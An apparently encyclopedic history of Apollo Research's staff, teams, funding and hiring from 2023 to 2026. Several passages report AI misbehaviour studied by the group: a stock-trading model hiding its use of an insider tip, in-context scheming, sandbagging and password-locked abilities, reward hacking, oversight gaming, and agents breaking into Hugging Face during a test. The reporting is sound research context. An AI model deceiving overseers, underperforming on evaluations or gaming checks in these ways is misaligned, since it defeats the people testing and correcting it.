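# Apollo Research: its staff, leadership and team changes since 2023

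## Assembling the first team in 2023

Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests frontier AI models, the most capable ones, for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend. It mainly uses evaluations ("evals"), which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to evaluate models before release, according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, the Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive. It also works on AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that oversee AI, and builds Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents for harmful actions as they work. When its founders announced it in May 2023, Apollo had a research plan, some starter funding and a list of eight people.

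The plan called for evaluation researchers, who test how a model behaves in a given situation, and interpretability researchers, who try to explain that behaviour from the model's internal workings. Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing Apollo Research*, wanted both because they expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test. (They wrote of "deception" and "deceptive alignment", ideas closely related to what Apollo now calls scheming.) A model that can tell whether it is being tested can behave well in the test and differently in real use, so a good score is weak evidence that it is safe. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call this kind of self-knowledge situational awareness and warn that it makes safety tests fail without anyone noticing. Hobbhahn still had this concern in September 2025, when he told the interviewer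 Rob Wiblin that models' ability to notice tests might be improving faster than testers' ability to test them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues thought interpretability was still too immature to use on state-of-the-art models, so they split the research into an interpretability arm and an evaluation arm, which they hoped to join later. In a December 2023 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Deception, Interpretability, and Affordances with Apollo Research CEO Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn put the split at half and half and said that either method alone seemed "somewhat insufficient". The evaluation arm would break deception into parts, such as having goals, reasoning about how to achieve them and being situationally aware, and test for those parts first. In a comment under the announcement, Hobbhahn said researchers would begin with a lot of "handholding", using prompts and extra training to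 help the model towards deception, then gradually remove that help, and only later ask which training methods make models deceptive. The interpretability arm had two speculative methods to try, with instructions to "fail fast".

This was an expensive way to staff an evaluator, because Apollo would be paying for basic research that was still some way from being useful in real audits. ARC Evals (now METR), the nearest comparable group, tested for a wider range of dangerous abilities but, as Hobbhahn and colleagues understood it, relied mostly on behavioural tools at the time.

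### The eight starting members

Hobbhahn said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that he committed to founding Apollo in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. He was then finishing a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning at Tübingen and working part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. The announcement came at the end of May, first in a short version on the website of Apollo Research (2023) and a day later in a longer one on the forum LessWrong. Rethink Priorities, an established charity, was the fiscal sponsor, which meant it held the funds and employed the staff while Apollo had no legal entity of its own. The longer version of the announcement lists the "starting members".

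| Starting member | Role in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Director and CEO |
| Beren Millidge | No role; "left on good terms to pursue a different opportunity" |
| Lee Sharkey | Research and strategy lead, vice-president |
| Dan Braun | Lead engineer |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Research scientist |
| Jérémy Scheurer | Research scientist, due to arrive some months later |
| Mikita Balesni | Research scientist |
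| Chris Akin | Chief operating officer (COO) |

Three of them came from Conjecture, another London group working on AI safety. According to his CV, Millidge was head of research there from September 2022 and managed four full-time researchers and two interns. Sharkey and Braun were research engineers, according to MATS's profile *Lee Sharkey* and Braun's homepage, *About me*. Braun had earlier written bridge-playing software and models for sports betting. Sharkey had been trying to look inside AI systems since at least 2021, when he described in his CV (Sharkey, 2021) a study of what happens inside agents trained by trial and error, with safety monitoring as the eventual aim.

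The three from Conjecture had all co-written *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), which proposes describing a neural network by the regions into which its neurons divide the space of possible inputs. The paper starts from the problem that many single neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A likely cause is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

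Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then worked on superposition together. In Conjecture's interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made artificial data from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. They trained a small network to reconstruct the data, with a penalty for using many features at once, and it recovered the original features. The results on a small language model looked different, and they could not tell whether the method had worked. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from January and February 2023, they raised the ratio of features to dimensions from two to eight and switched to a much smaller language model. Some of the features were now readable (one picked out commas after numbers, another Greek letters), though several still mixed unrelated meanings.

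So these three were working together in the month Hobbhahn made his decision. The announcement mentions continuing "an existing approach" to superposition, which is most likely theirs. They may not have brought the software with them. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data and shared its own code because the original was proprietary.

Bushnaq, the other interpretability researcher, has a doctorate in physics. He began a research project at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, continued it with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, and then brought it to Apollo. Bushnaq later wrote that without the camp he would probably have found a job in AI safety at least a year later, and perhaps not at all. Hobbhahn seems to have attended the same edition, since he dates his to 2021/22 and Bushnaq dates his to spring 2022, but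 this doesn't show that they worked together. On his homepage, Hobbhahn describes his camp project as a study of "reflection mechanisms" under Beth Barnes, which does not sound like interpretability.

On the evaluation side, Hobbhahn and Balesni had both gone through MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. Hobbhahn worked on deceptive alignment under Evan Hubinger. Balesni worked under Owain Evans of Oxford, which led to *Taken out of context*, a paper that already lists him under Apollo's name. Berglund and colleagues trained language models on written descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, for instance that the "Pangolin" chatbot answers in German. They then asked the models to respond as Pangolin, without examples or a reminder about German. Models that had seen each description in a single wording failed. When the researchers paraphrased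 every description 300 ways, models began to succeed, and larger ones did better. Although this is a toy task, it bears directly on the founders' worry about tests, because a model that can act on a description it read in training has one of the abilities it would need to pass a safety test it had only read about.

Scheurer's earlier work was on training models to do what people want. He has a master's degree from ETH Zurich and had worked at FAR.AI with Ethan Perez, according to MATS's profile *Jérémy Scheurer*. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer and colleagues used written comments instead of ratings, and brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising with only 100 samples of feedback. By August 2023, he was leading Apollo's evaluation work jointly with Balesni, according to an Apollo Research hiring post.

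Akin was the only starting member who was not a researcher or engineer. He had spent fifteen years building operations and commercial teams, work that included launching consumer brands in East Africa, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Chris Akin*. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) recalls being "really worried" before Apollo started that operations would hold it back, and says he stopped worrying once he saw how many good operations people wanted to work in the field.

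Nobody on the list had a governance role. Hobbhahn told Cognitive Revolution that he had planned to hold off on governance work for about the first two years, until the research was solid enough to present to lawmakers. But lawmakers took an interest sooner than he expected.

### Co-founders, and the first departure

Not all eight starting members were co-founders. Hobbhahn calls himself a co-founder, and Apollo Research's website still gave him that title in autumn 2026. He called Sharkey "my co founder" in the 2023 interview, and MATS also describes Sharkey as a co-founder. Braun and Balesni each call themselves a "founding member", which fits the list of eight. Apollo's website lists Akin as COO and doesn't mention founding.

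In his CV, Millidge calls himself "one of four cofounders" but doesn't name the other three. If he is right, Hobbhahn and Sharkey are presumably two of them, and the third remains unidentified. His own claim to be a cofounder looks sound in any case, since he lists fundraising, organisational set-up, direction-setting and hiring the initial team among the things he helped with.

Millidge was the first to leave, to start Zyphra, an AI company where he became chief scientist. The announcement, dated 30 May, describes him as having already left, but his CV lists him at Apollo from May to July 2023. Someone may have added the remark later, though this is a guess. The post changed at least once, on 4 June, and it lists Millidge as an author, which would be a little odd if he had already left. Either way, Apollo lost a founder within about two months. Judging by the starting members' own pages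 and profiles, he was also the only one of its researchers who had run a full-time research team before.

### Why start with eight?

Hobbhahn and colleagues called their team "unusually large" for a new organisation, but expected it to work because many of them had worked together before and they all agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. They also thought the agenda needed engineers and hands-on researchers more than it needed ideas. If that is right, extra people would have been useful from the first day because there were already experiments to run.

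The public record supports the first reason for only part of the team, and the second is hard to check from outside. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had clearly worked together closely. No paper or biography from before Apollo shows a similar tie among Hobbhahn, Balesni and Scheurer, who were to do or guide the evaluations, or between any of them and the Conjecture group. They may have worked together without publishing, and AI safety was a small field in 2023. But after Millidge left, the only well-documented partnership remaining was between Sharkey and Braun, who both worked on interpretability.

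The figure of eight also slightly overstates the team's size. Without Millidge, and before Scheurer joined, the team had six people, five of them researchers or engineers. Five is within the range Hobbhahn recommended that September, when he advised new founders to start as a group of two to five, with independent funding, and spend half a year seeing whether they worked well together before making anything permanent. He suggested programmes like MATS as a good place for this trial. Apollo had skipped the trial, at least as an organisation, and relied instead on its members already knowing each other.

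The founders saw a risk in growing too fast and wrote that it would be wise to "take a few months to consolidate" before adding people. But in the same passage they said that they had the management capacity for more staff, that money was the real constraint, and that they would start hiring soon if they got it. They seem to have chosen to hire sooner. On 4 June, five days after the announcement, they raised their estimate of how much extra funding they could use and said they had adjusted their hiring plans. By August Apollo Research was advertising for three to seven more researchers and engineers, saying that its existing teams could easily absorb them.

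## Organising the researchers into teams

By August 2023, Apollo's two research arms had become two teams. According to Apollo's hiring post that month, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led evaluations with advice from Marius Hobbhahn, and Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led interpretability with advice from Lee Sharkey, by then chief strategy officer. Apollo planned to make two to four job offers for evaluations and one to three for interpretability.

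After the first year, the interpretability team was about as large as the evaluations team and, if anything, slightly larger. Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)*, which lists the organisation's posts with their authors, gives eleven names for the one-year update of May 2024. Six worked on interpretability: Sharkey, Bushnaq, Braun and three newcomers, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel. The other five were Hobbhahn, Balesni, Scheurer and the new evaluators Alexander Meinke and Rusheb Shah. Bilal Chughtai joined the interpretability team later.

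### The interpretability team

The team first built on the sparse autoencoders that Sharkey and Braun had worked on at Conjecture. A sparse autoencoder normally learns to reproduce a larger network's internal activity, so it can waste features on details that don't affect the network's output. Braun led a project on end-to-end sparse dictionary learning, which trains the autoencoder to preserve that output instead. This method explained more of the network's performance with fewer features.

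Bushnaq led a more ambitious project, the Local Interaction Basis. Its theory builds on the fact that many changes to a network's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) don't affect its performance. The method was meant to remove these irrelevant parts by describing each layer in new coordinates, chosen so that every feature matters to the computation and affects as few features as possible in the next layer. If this had worked on a language model, researchers could have read the model somewhat like a wiring diagram. The method helped on small networks but brought no substantial improvement on language models, and Apollo Research (2024) called the results "mostly negative" in its review of the first year.

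In the same review, Apollo admits two mistakes. One was that the team shared none of its interpretability work for six months, because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable models. In its August 2023 hiring post, Apollo therefore invited people to work on a new approach that it would not describe. The lack of outside feedback did more harm than Apollo had expected, though it was still unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time.

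The team's other mistake was trying to do too much at once. It tried to develop a new theory and a new method from scratch in about nine months, which made it hard to check any one part separately. It also moved to large models before it was confident about the toy models. The founders had told the interpretability arm to "fail fast", but this approach failed slowly. It probably also took up much of the arm's time, since every interpretability researcher on the May 2024 list except Sharkey co-wrote the Local Interaction Basis post. Secrecy probably made the problem of scope worse, because outside readers might have spotted a weak part sooner.

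The team was more careful with its next method, parameter decomposition. Sparse autoencoders find features in a network's activations, the values it computes for a particular input, but they don't show how the parameters produce those features. Parameter decomposition tries to split the parameters into a small set of simple subnetworks that together give the shortest description of what the network does. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), the team spent six months testing its choices of method on toy networks designed for the purpose and challenging its own theoretical assumptions. In December 2024 it reported encouraging results but said challenges remained, and it published an early version of the method the following month.

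Another project came closest to joining the two research arms, as the founders had hoped to do. The team trained probes, simple detectors that read a language model's internal activity, to tell when the model was being deceptive. Preliminary results suggested that probes could be one layer of defence among several but were not reliable enough to use alone. The founders had wanted this kind of evidence from interpretability.

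In December 2024 Apollo still had large plans for the team. It argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier companies, and that an outside organisation should improve and attack the field's methods, including flawed ones that Apollo had helped to develop. Apollo wrote that it "would like to become that organization". Sharkey was already reviewing the field's open problems with many prominent researchers, to prepare for a funding programme that a large philanthropic donor had commissioned Apollo to design. But Apollo was still looking for a large funder for its own expansion.

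### The evaluations team

Within months, the evaluators had a demonstration ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave a language model the role of a stock trader, put it under pressure to perform and passed it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The three researchers were the team's two leads and their adviser, nearly the whole team at the time.

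Outside organisations also wanted this kind of work. By May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute had contracted Apollo to build deception evaluations, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's service for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model) for weaknesses before the service was released. The first-year review mentions no similar customer for interpretability.

The evaluators had their own problem with scope, however. They set out to build a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it. They wanted to show from start to finish how training that rewards only outcomes could make a model deceptive. They expected a big project, but it turned out to be much bigger than that, so they cut it down to a small part of the original question. Apollo Research still thought it was right to take on ambitious projects but promised to scale them down sooner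 when they proved too hard.

During 2024 the team organised its work around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It proposed three arguments that a developer could make about scheming:

- The model is not capable of scheming.
- The model could scheme but could not do serious harm by it.
- The developer's controls would keep the risk low even if the model were a competent schemer.

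Until about November 2024, most of the team's tests supported the argument from inability. The team then found, in its paper on in-context scheming, that several frontier models could scheme, and Apollo concluded that developers could no longer rely on that argument in general. The team therefore planned to spend the next six months building tests of harm, such as whether a model could plant a complex backdoor in another AI system or steer a safety researcher's work. It planned to turn to testing controls from around the second quarter of 2025.

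The author lists of the team's main papers suggest that it rotated its project leads. Scheurer was first author of the insider-trading paper. Meinke was first author of the in-context scheming paper, followed by Bronson Schoen, Scheurer, Balesni, Shah and Hobbhahn. Schoen was first author of the 2025 anti-scheming study, which Apollo wrote with OpenAI researchers. First authorship is only a rough sign of who led a project, but the pattern fits a late 2024 job advertisement in which Apollo said Hobbhahn "manages and advises" while members lead individual projects.

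In the anti-scheming study, the team moved from detecting bad behaviour to trying to train it away. The researchers built 26 evaluations for covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test, then tested a training method meant to reduce such actions. According to Apollo Research, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some of this improvement may come from models noticing that they are being tested, because Apollo has also found that models appear better aligned when they reason about being overseen.

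### Two job advertisements, and the end of interpretability

Two advertisements for evaluators, neither with a posting date, show how the organisation changed in less than a year. Apollo Research's *Evals Member Of The Technical Staff* is probably from the last weeks of 2024. It mentions a recent switch to Inspect, a software framework for evaluations, which Apollo announced on 13 November 2024, and applications closed on 12 January 2025. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) is probably from September or the very start of October, since it mentions the anti-scheming study, published in September 2025, and lists interviews from early October.

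| | Late 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 12 January 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Evaluators, besides Hobbhahn | Balesni, Scheurer, Meinke, Shah, Schoen, Axel Højmark | The same six, plus Andrei Matveiakin, Felix Hofstätter, Nix (Nicholas) Goldowsky-Dill, Teun van der Weij and Alex Lloyd |
| Teams they would sometimes work with | Interpretability and governance | Governance |
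| Work on controlling AI systems | Planned for the second quarter of 2025 | Part of the job |
| Interpretability | Part of Apollo's basic approach | "We are not hiring for interpretability roles" |

By the time of the later advertisement, the evaluations team had nearly doubled without losing anyone, and the description of Apollo's teams no longer included an interpretability team. Goldowsky-Dill, who had worked on the Local Interaction Basis, was now an evaluator. Apollo gave no reason for the change in the advertisement. Lack of money is an obvious possible reason, because Apollo's plan for a bigger interpretability group had depended on a funder it had not yet found, but this is a guess.

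Sharkey signed Apollo's update of 13 December 2024 as chief strategy officer. By June 2025, he was describing himself on the forum LessWrong as working in London for Goodfire, an interpretability company. MATS lists him as a principal investigator at Goodfire, with a team that works on parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and Braun appear to have moved with the project. The three published its next version, stochastic parameter decomposition, in 2025, and MATS now lists Bushnaq as joint mentor of Sharkey's research stream. Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind.

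Apollo funded the slow early stages of this research, including a long project that mostly failed. Goodfire is now continuing work on the method that came out of it, while Apollo has lost half of its original research plan.

In July 2026, Apollo Research's team page still listed nine of the eleven evaluators from the later advertisement. Balesni and Goldowsky-Dill were missing, but that alone does not show that they had left. Of the four people who led the teams in August 2023, only Scheurer was still listed. Almost all the researchers and engineers now had the same title, "member of technical staff", so their titles do not show who worked on what.

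### The science of scheming

In May 2026 Apollo changed its research priorities again. Its first priority became the "science of scheming", which studies whether and how scheming will arise in future models, and its second became evaluations. *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that tests of today's models are useful for forming hypotheses about current training methods but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

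The team's two central questions are now whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo expects both problems to get harder as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on long, multi-step tasks. Such training could push models to deceive subtly, break rules and gather resources. The researchers are therefore measuring whether misalignment gets worse as this kind of training increases.

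They are also studying what they call oversight gaming, where a model works out what its overseers are checking and behaves accordingly. Apollo wants to know when this behaviour appears during training, how it affects attempts to correct the model, and how to detect it if the model's written reasoning becomes harder to read or stops matching what the model does. It considers these questions much easier to study than a year earlier, because researchers now have examples that arose naturally in frontier training, not only artificial ones.

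The founders had an earlier form of this worry in 2023 and hired interpretability researchers to address it. In 2026, Apollo responded mainly by studying the training that produces such models.

Apollo continued to run evaluations, which it still considered central to the agenda because researchers need to compare many models to tell a general pattern from one model's quirk. In July 2026, for example, it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) for strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage, and compared it with checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. But to study how scheming arises, researchers also need access to the training process, which only the developer can give.

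### Six evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that external evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. External evaluators had usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. The paper argues that this is too late, because a model could already have done damage while the company was using it internally, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Outsiders who see only the model also cannot judge the company's own safeguards, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's main example was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem had arisen well before any final checkpoint existed.

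On 16 November OpenAI announced a smaller version of this idea. Apollo would send six people to work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years of work, from an organisation that had listed 27 members of technical staff in July. The six would look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had already set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

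1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring subversion out.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning that leads to subversion.

The terms gave Apollo some independence. It would publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and Apollo could explain how any removal affected its conclusions. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo could not publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could disclose the refusal.

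Critics mostly objected to the limits on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Under the pilot, evaluators had to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them but was not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the outside assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought talking to staff was important because it reveals what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

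OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI is now using two separate organisations for the two methods that Apollo's founders wanted to combine in one. The arrangement also differs somewhat from the founders' plan since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

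Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much the six evaluators could examine. Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If he is right, the evaluators could examine at most a small part of the claim about training and none of the other three claims. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and accused Meinke of trying to influence decisions during the discussions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Nightingale considered the access too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. On 5 December, the two sides were still negotiating.

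## Recruiting and keeping staff, and the ties to MATS

In mid-2023 Apollo Research had a staff of seven, made up of six researchers and engineers and its COO, Chris Akin, according to *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, its request on the funding site Manifund. Apollo predicted there that it would have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it could pay for them. It reached the bottom of that range, growing from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents (counting two half-time employees as one) in about eight months, according to its first-year review. It hired five more full-time staff in the second half of 2024.

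The later figures come from two versions of Apollo Research's team page, *Team* from late January 2026 and *About Apollo* from July. The July figure leaves out four directors and advisers.

| Date | Staff | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 7 | Six technical staff and the COO |
| May 2024 | 15 | FTE |
| December 2024 | Up to 20 | The 15 plus five hires, if nobody had left |
| January 2026 | 21 | Names on the team page |
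| July 2026 | 36 | Names on the team page |

Apollo therefore barely grew during 2025, probably because its new evaluators only replaced the interpretability researchers who left. The next jump in headcount came after December 2025, when Apollo advertised for researchers, evaluation engineers and software engineers at the same time. In a mid-2026 job advertisement, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, Apollo put its team at about 35 in London and Europe and aimed to grow by at least half, to more than 50 people.

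Of the eight starting members, only Marius Hobbhahn, Akin and Jérémy Scheurer were on the July 2026 page. That count makes Apollo's record of keeping staff look worse than it is, because Millidge left almost at once, and Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq belonged to the interpretability team, which Apollo no longer has. Of the five not on the page, only Mikita Balesni, who now lists Apollo among his previous jobs, worked on evaluations. Most of the other evaluators were still at Apollo in July.

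### Money, pay and lost candidates

In the Manifund request, Apollo put the yearly cost of one technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000, including a London salary, benefits, visa sponsorship, computing and other overheads. Its largest early funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) lists a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Apollo another $2,178,700 for general support.

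By simple arithmetic, the first grant would pay for between 6.1 and 10.2 person-years of technical work, and the second between 8.7 and 14.5. At the $200,000 per person Apollo used in its own planning, the 15 people it had in May 2024 would cost $3 million a year, so the second grant would pay for about 11 of them for a year. This estimate is rough because not all 15 were technical staff.

Apollo also had other funders, but in mid-2023 it had only enough money to run its existing team for about a year. It asked Manifund's donors for about $600,000 to hire three more people. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Tristan Hume, who choose grants for Manifund, decided to give a combined $300,000. Hubinger declared a conflict of interest because he had mentored Hobbhahn at MATS.

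Hubinger was also wary of giving Apollo so much money that it would hire too fast. Apollo replied that growing too slowly was the greater danger. It could postpone the next hiring round if the first went badly, but it could not add people quickly, because a round took about three months from the advertisement to the first day at work. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the harm of hiring someone who is a bad fit. Apollo did not report any trouble absorbing new staff, who were usually ready to contribute to the main projects within a week or two.

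Apollo had trouble competing for staff. In the request, it said that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind paid 2 to 10 times as much as it did, and that a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before equity. Apollo hoped to narrow the gap to between 1.5 and 5 times. It also expected its short runway (the time before its money ran out) to put off experienced candidates, and wanted a runway of more than ten months.

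In its first-year review, Apollo Research said that some people it wanted to hire or keep had taken jobs in industry. It could not pay what they expected, and its funding was too uncertain for it to make firm offers to exceptional candidates quickly. Apollo did not say how many people it lost this way, or how many of them were already on its staff. Fundraising also took much more of its leaders' time than they had expected, which left them less time for other work.

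By December 2024, Apollo Research said it had dealt with most of the problems in that review, but fundraising was still taking its leaders away from technical work and management. Its runway averaged nine months, slightly less than it had wanted in 2023. It also wanted to "pay less uncompetitive salaries".

Yet in the same report Apollo said that all five of its recent hires had been its first-choice candidates, and that applicants were becoming more senior. So low pay did not stop it from filling the few jobs it could afford to offer. But five hires is a small sample, and people who want a salary like Anthropic's may never apply to Apollo.

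Pay had improved by autumn 2025, when the advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* offered £100,000 to £200,000, or about $135,000 to $270,000. The salary alone was roughly what Apollo had budgeted in 2023 for the total cost of an employee. *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, published in 2026 shortly after Apollo announced that it was becoming a company, gives the same range in pounds and adds equity. Anthropic's London pay range in 2023 was 2.1 times as high at the top and 2.5 times as high at the bottom, which is within Apollo's target. Anthropic seems likely to have raised its pay since then, which would make the current gap larger.

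### The hiring process

By late 2026 Apollo had a standard process for all its roles. Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* sets out the stages:

1. **Application.** Apollo reviews the candidate's CV and answers to a few questions.
2. **Screening call (30 minutes).** The interviewer asks about past work and achievements, why the candidate wants the job, whether they share Apollo's mission, and practical matters.
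3. **Take-home task (2 to 2.5 hours).** The candidate works alone on something close to a real task from the job.
4. **Role interviews (usually three, an hour each).** These test the candidate on actual engineering, research, governance or operations work, depending on the role.
5. **Interview with leadership (one hour).** This returns to the mission, checks whether the candidate would fit Apollo's culture, and settles practical matters.

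A successful candidate therefore spends about seven hours on the process after applying, including at least five on work similar to the job. In its autumn 2025 advertisement, Apollo promised not to hold "LeetCode-style" interviews, which use the general programming puzzles many software companies set, and suggested that candidates prepare by building their own evaluations. This makes sense for Apollo, because someone can be good at puzzles and still be bad at noticing that a model failed a test for an uninteresting reason.

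Apollo uses AI tools to help sort CVs, though a person also reads every one. It aims for new staff to start within three months of applying, about as long as a hiring round took in 2023.

Apollo doesn't offer internships, so it has no programme of its own for trying people out before hiring them. But its staff regularly mentor in fellowship programmes, of which MATS has the closest ties to Apollo.

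### Staff who came through MATS

Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. He said that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let people get acquainted and follow each other's research without committing to anything. This may be how he knew Balesni. Asa Cooper Stickland, who wrote *Taken out of context* with Balesni, was in Hobbhahn's cohort in the winter of 2022–23, so Balesni may well have been there too.

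At least seven people who have worked at Apollo were MATS scholars:

| Name | Mentor at MATS | At Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | From the start |
| Mikita Balesni | Owain Evans | From the start |
| Alexander Meinke | Owain Evans | By May 2024 |
| Axel Højmark | Scheurer and Hobbhahn | By late 2024 |
| Teun van der Weij | Francis Rhys Ward | By autumn 2025 |
| Felix Hofstätter | Probably Ward | By autumn 2025 |
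| Victor Gillioz | Probably Alexander Turner and Alex Cloud | 2026 |

Six of the seven were at Apollo in autumn 2025, when the evaluations team had twelve people including Hobbhahn. So at least half of the team had been through the same programme.

Several of them had already worked on problems close to Apollo's own. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues studied sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail tests of dangerous knowledge while doing well on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. These results are important for an organisation that sells evaluations because they show how a developer, or a model, could make a dangerous system look safe. According to MATS's *Teun van der Weij*, he worked at a forecasting start-up between MATS and Apollo.

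During training, models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in how developers score them, for instance by writing code that passes a test without being correct. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues generated answers using prompts that discouraged this behaviour, then changed the prompts attached to those answers before training on them. This made models less likely to learn such tricks, including lying to users.

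Højmark is the only one of the seven known to have had mentors from Apollo. In the summer of 2024, he and Govind Pimpale worked with Scheurer and Hobbhahn on *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which compares six ways to predict how well AI agents will do on benchmarks. One way is to use a model's release date to estimate its rating against other models, then use that rating to estimate its benchmark score. Apollo Research described the two as "Apollo-external scholars" for this project, but by the end of 2024 Højmark was on the evaluations team. Pimpale was not on the team page in January 2026.

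### Apollo staff as mentors

Sharkey was Apollo's most productive mentor in its first year. The first-year review credits him with supervising four pieces of work by MATS scholars:

- Hoagy Cunningham and others on sparse autoencoders in language models (2023).
- Ellena Reid on the inner workings of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model (2023).
- Benjamin Wright on feature suppression, where a sparse autoencoder makes features look weaker than they are (2024).
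- Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, and how to stop them sharing features (2024).

The first became by far the best known. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, showed that the method worked on real language models, which the first experiments at Conjecture had left unclear. MATS counts 1,062 citations of the paper. It came out in 2023, when Apollo was keeping its own new interpretability research private. Apollo's most influential early contribution to the field may therefore have been one that Sharkey made with people who did not work there. None of his five scholars is in the byline of Apollo's May 2024 update or on the January 2026 team page.

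MATS also lists Scheurer as a mentor, alongside Hobbhahn. By 2026 Meinke and van der Weij, both former scholars, were running Apollo's stream on the science of scheming. MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming* asks applicants to have already led at least one research project, a high bar for someone entering the field. The mentors set the general direction and meet scholars for an hour a week by default, with more help over Slack.

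One of the projects they suggested builds on the "handholding" in Hobbhahn's 2023 plan. MATS scholars in the stream could measure how much of this help different models need before they become deceptive, and whether more capable models need less. If so, the trend might help predict when models will become deceptive without any help.

### A long look, from a narrow pool

Mentoring appeals to employers mainly because it gives them more time to assess a candidate. Apollo's interviews and take-home task last about seven hours in total, while MATS runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and selected scholars can continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. A mentor can see how someone picks an experiment, what they do when it fails and whether they finish. These things are hard to judge in an interview, and they matter a lot in a job where team members lead their own projects.

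The trial is also cheap for Apollo because MATS pays its scholars a stipend. It mostly takes up Apollo's mentors' time. Apollo has been short of money for most of its history, although its senior researchers' time has been scarce too.

Mentors learn a good deal about scholars, even though the scholars have already won a competitive place. According to MATS, mentors rated 56 scholars in the winter of 2023–24 and judged that 41% of them could get a safety job at an AI lab. Those are also the scholars better-paying labs are most likely to want.

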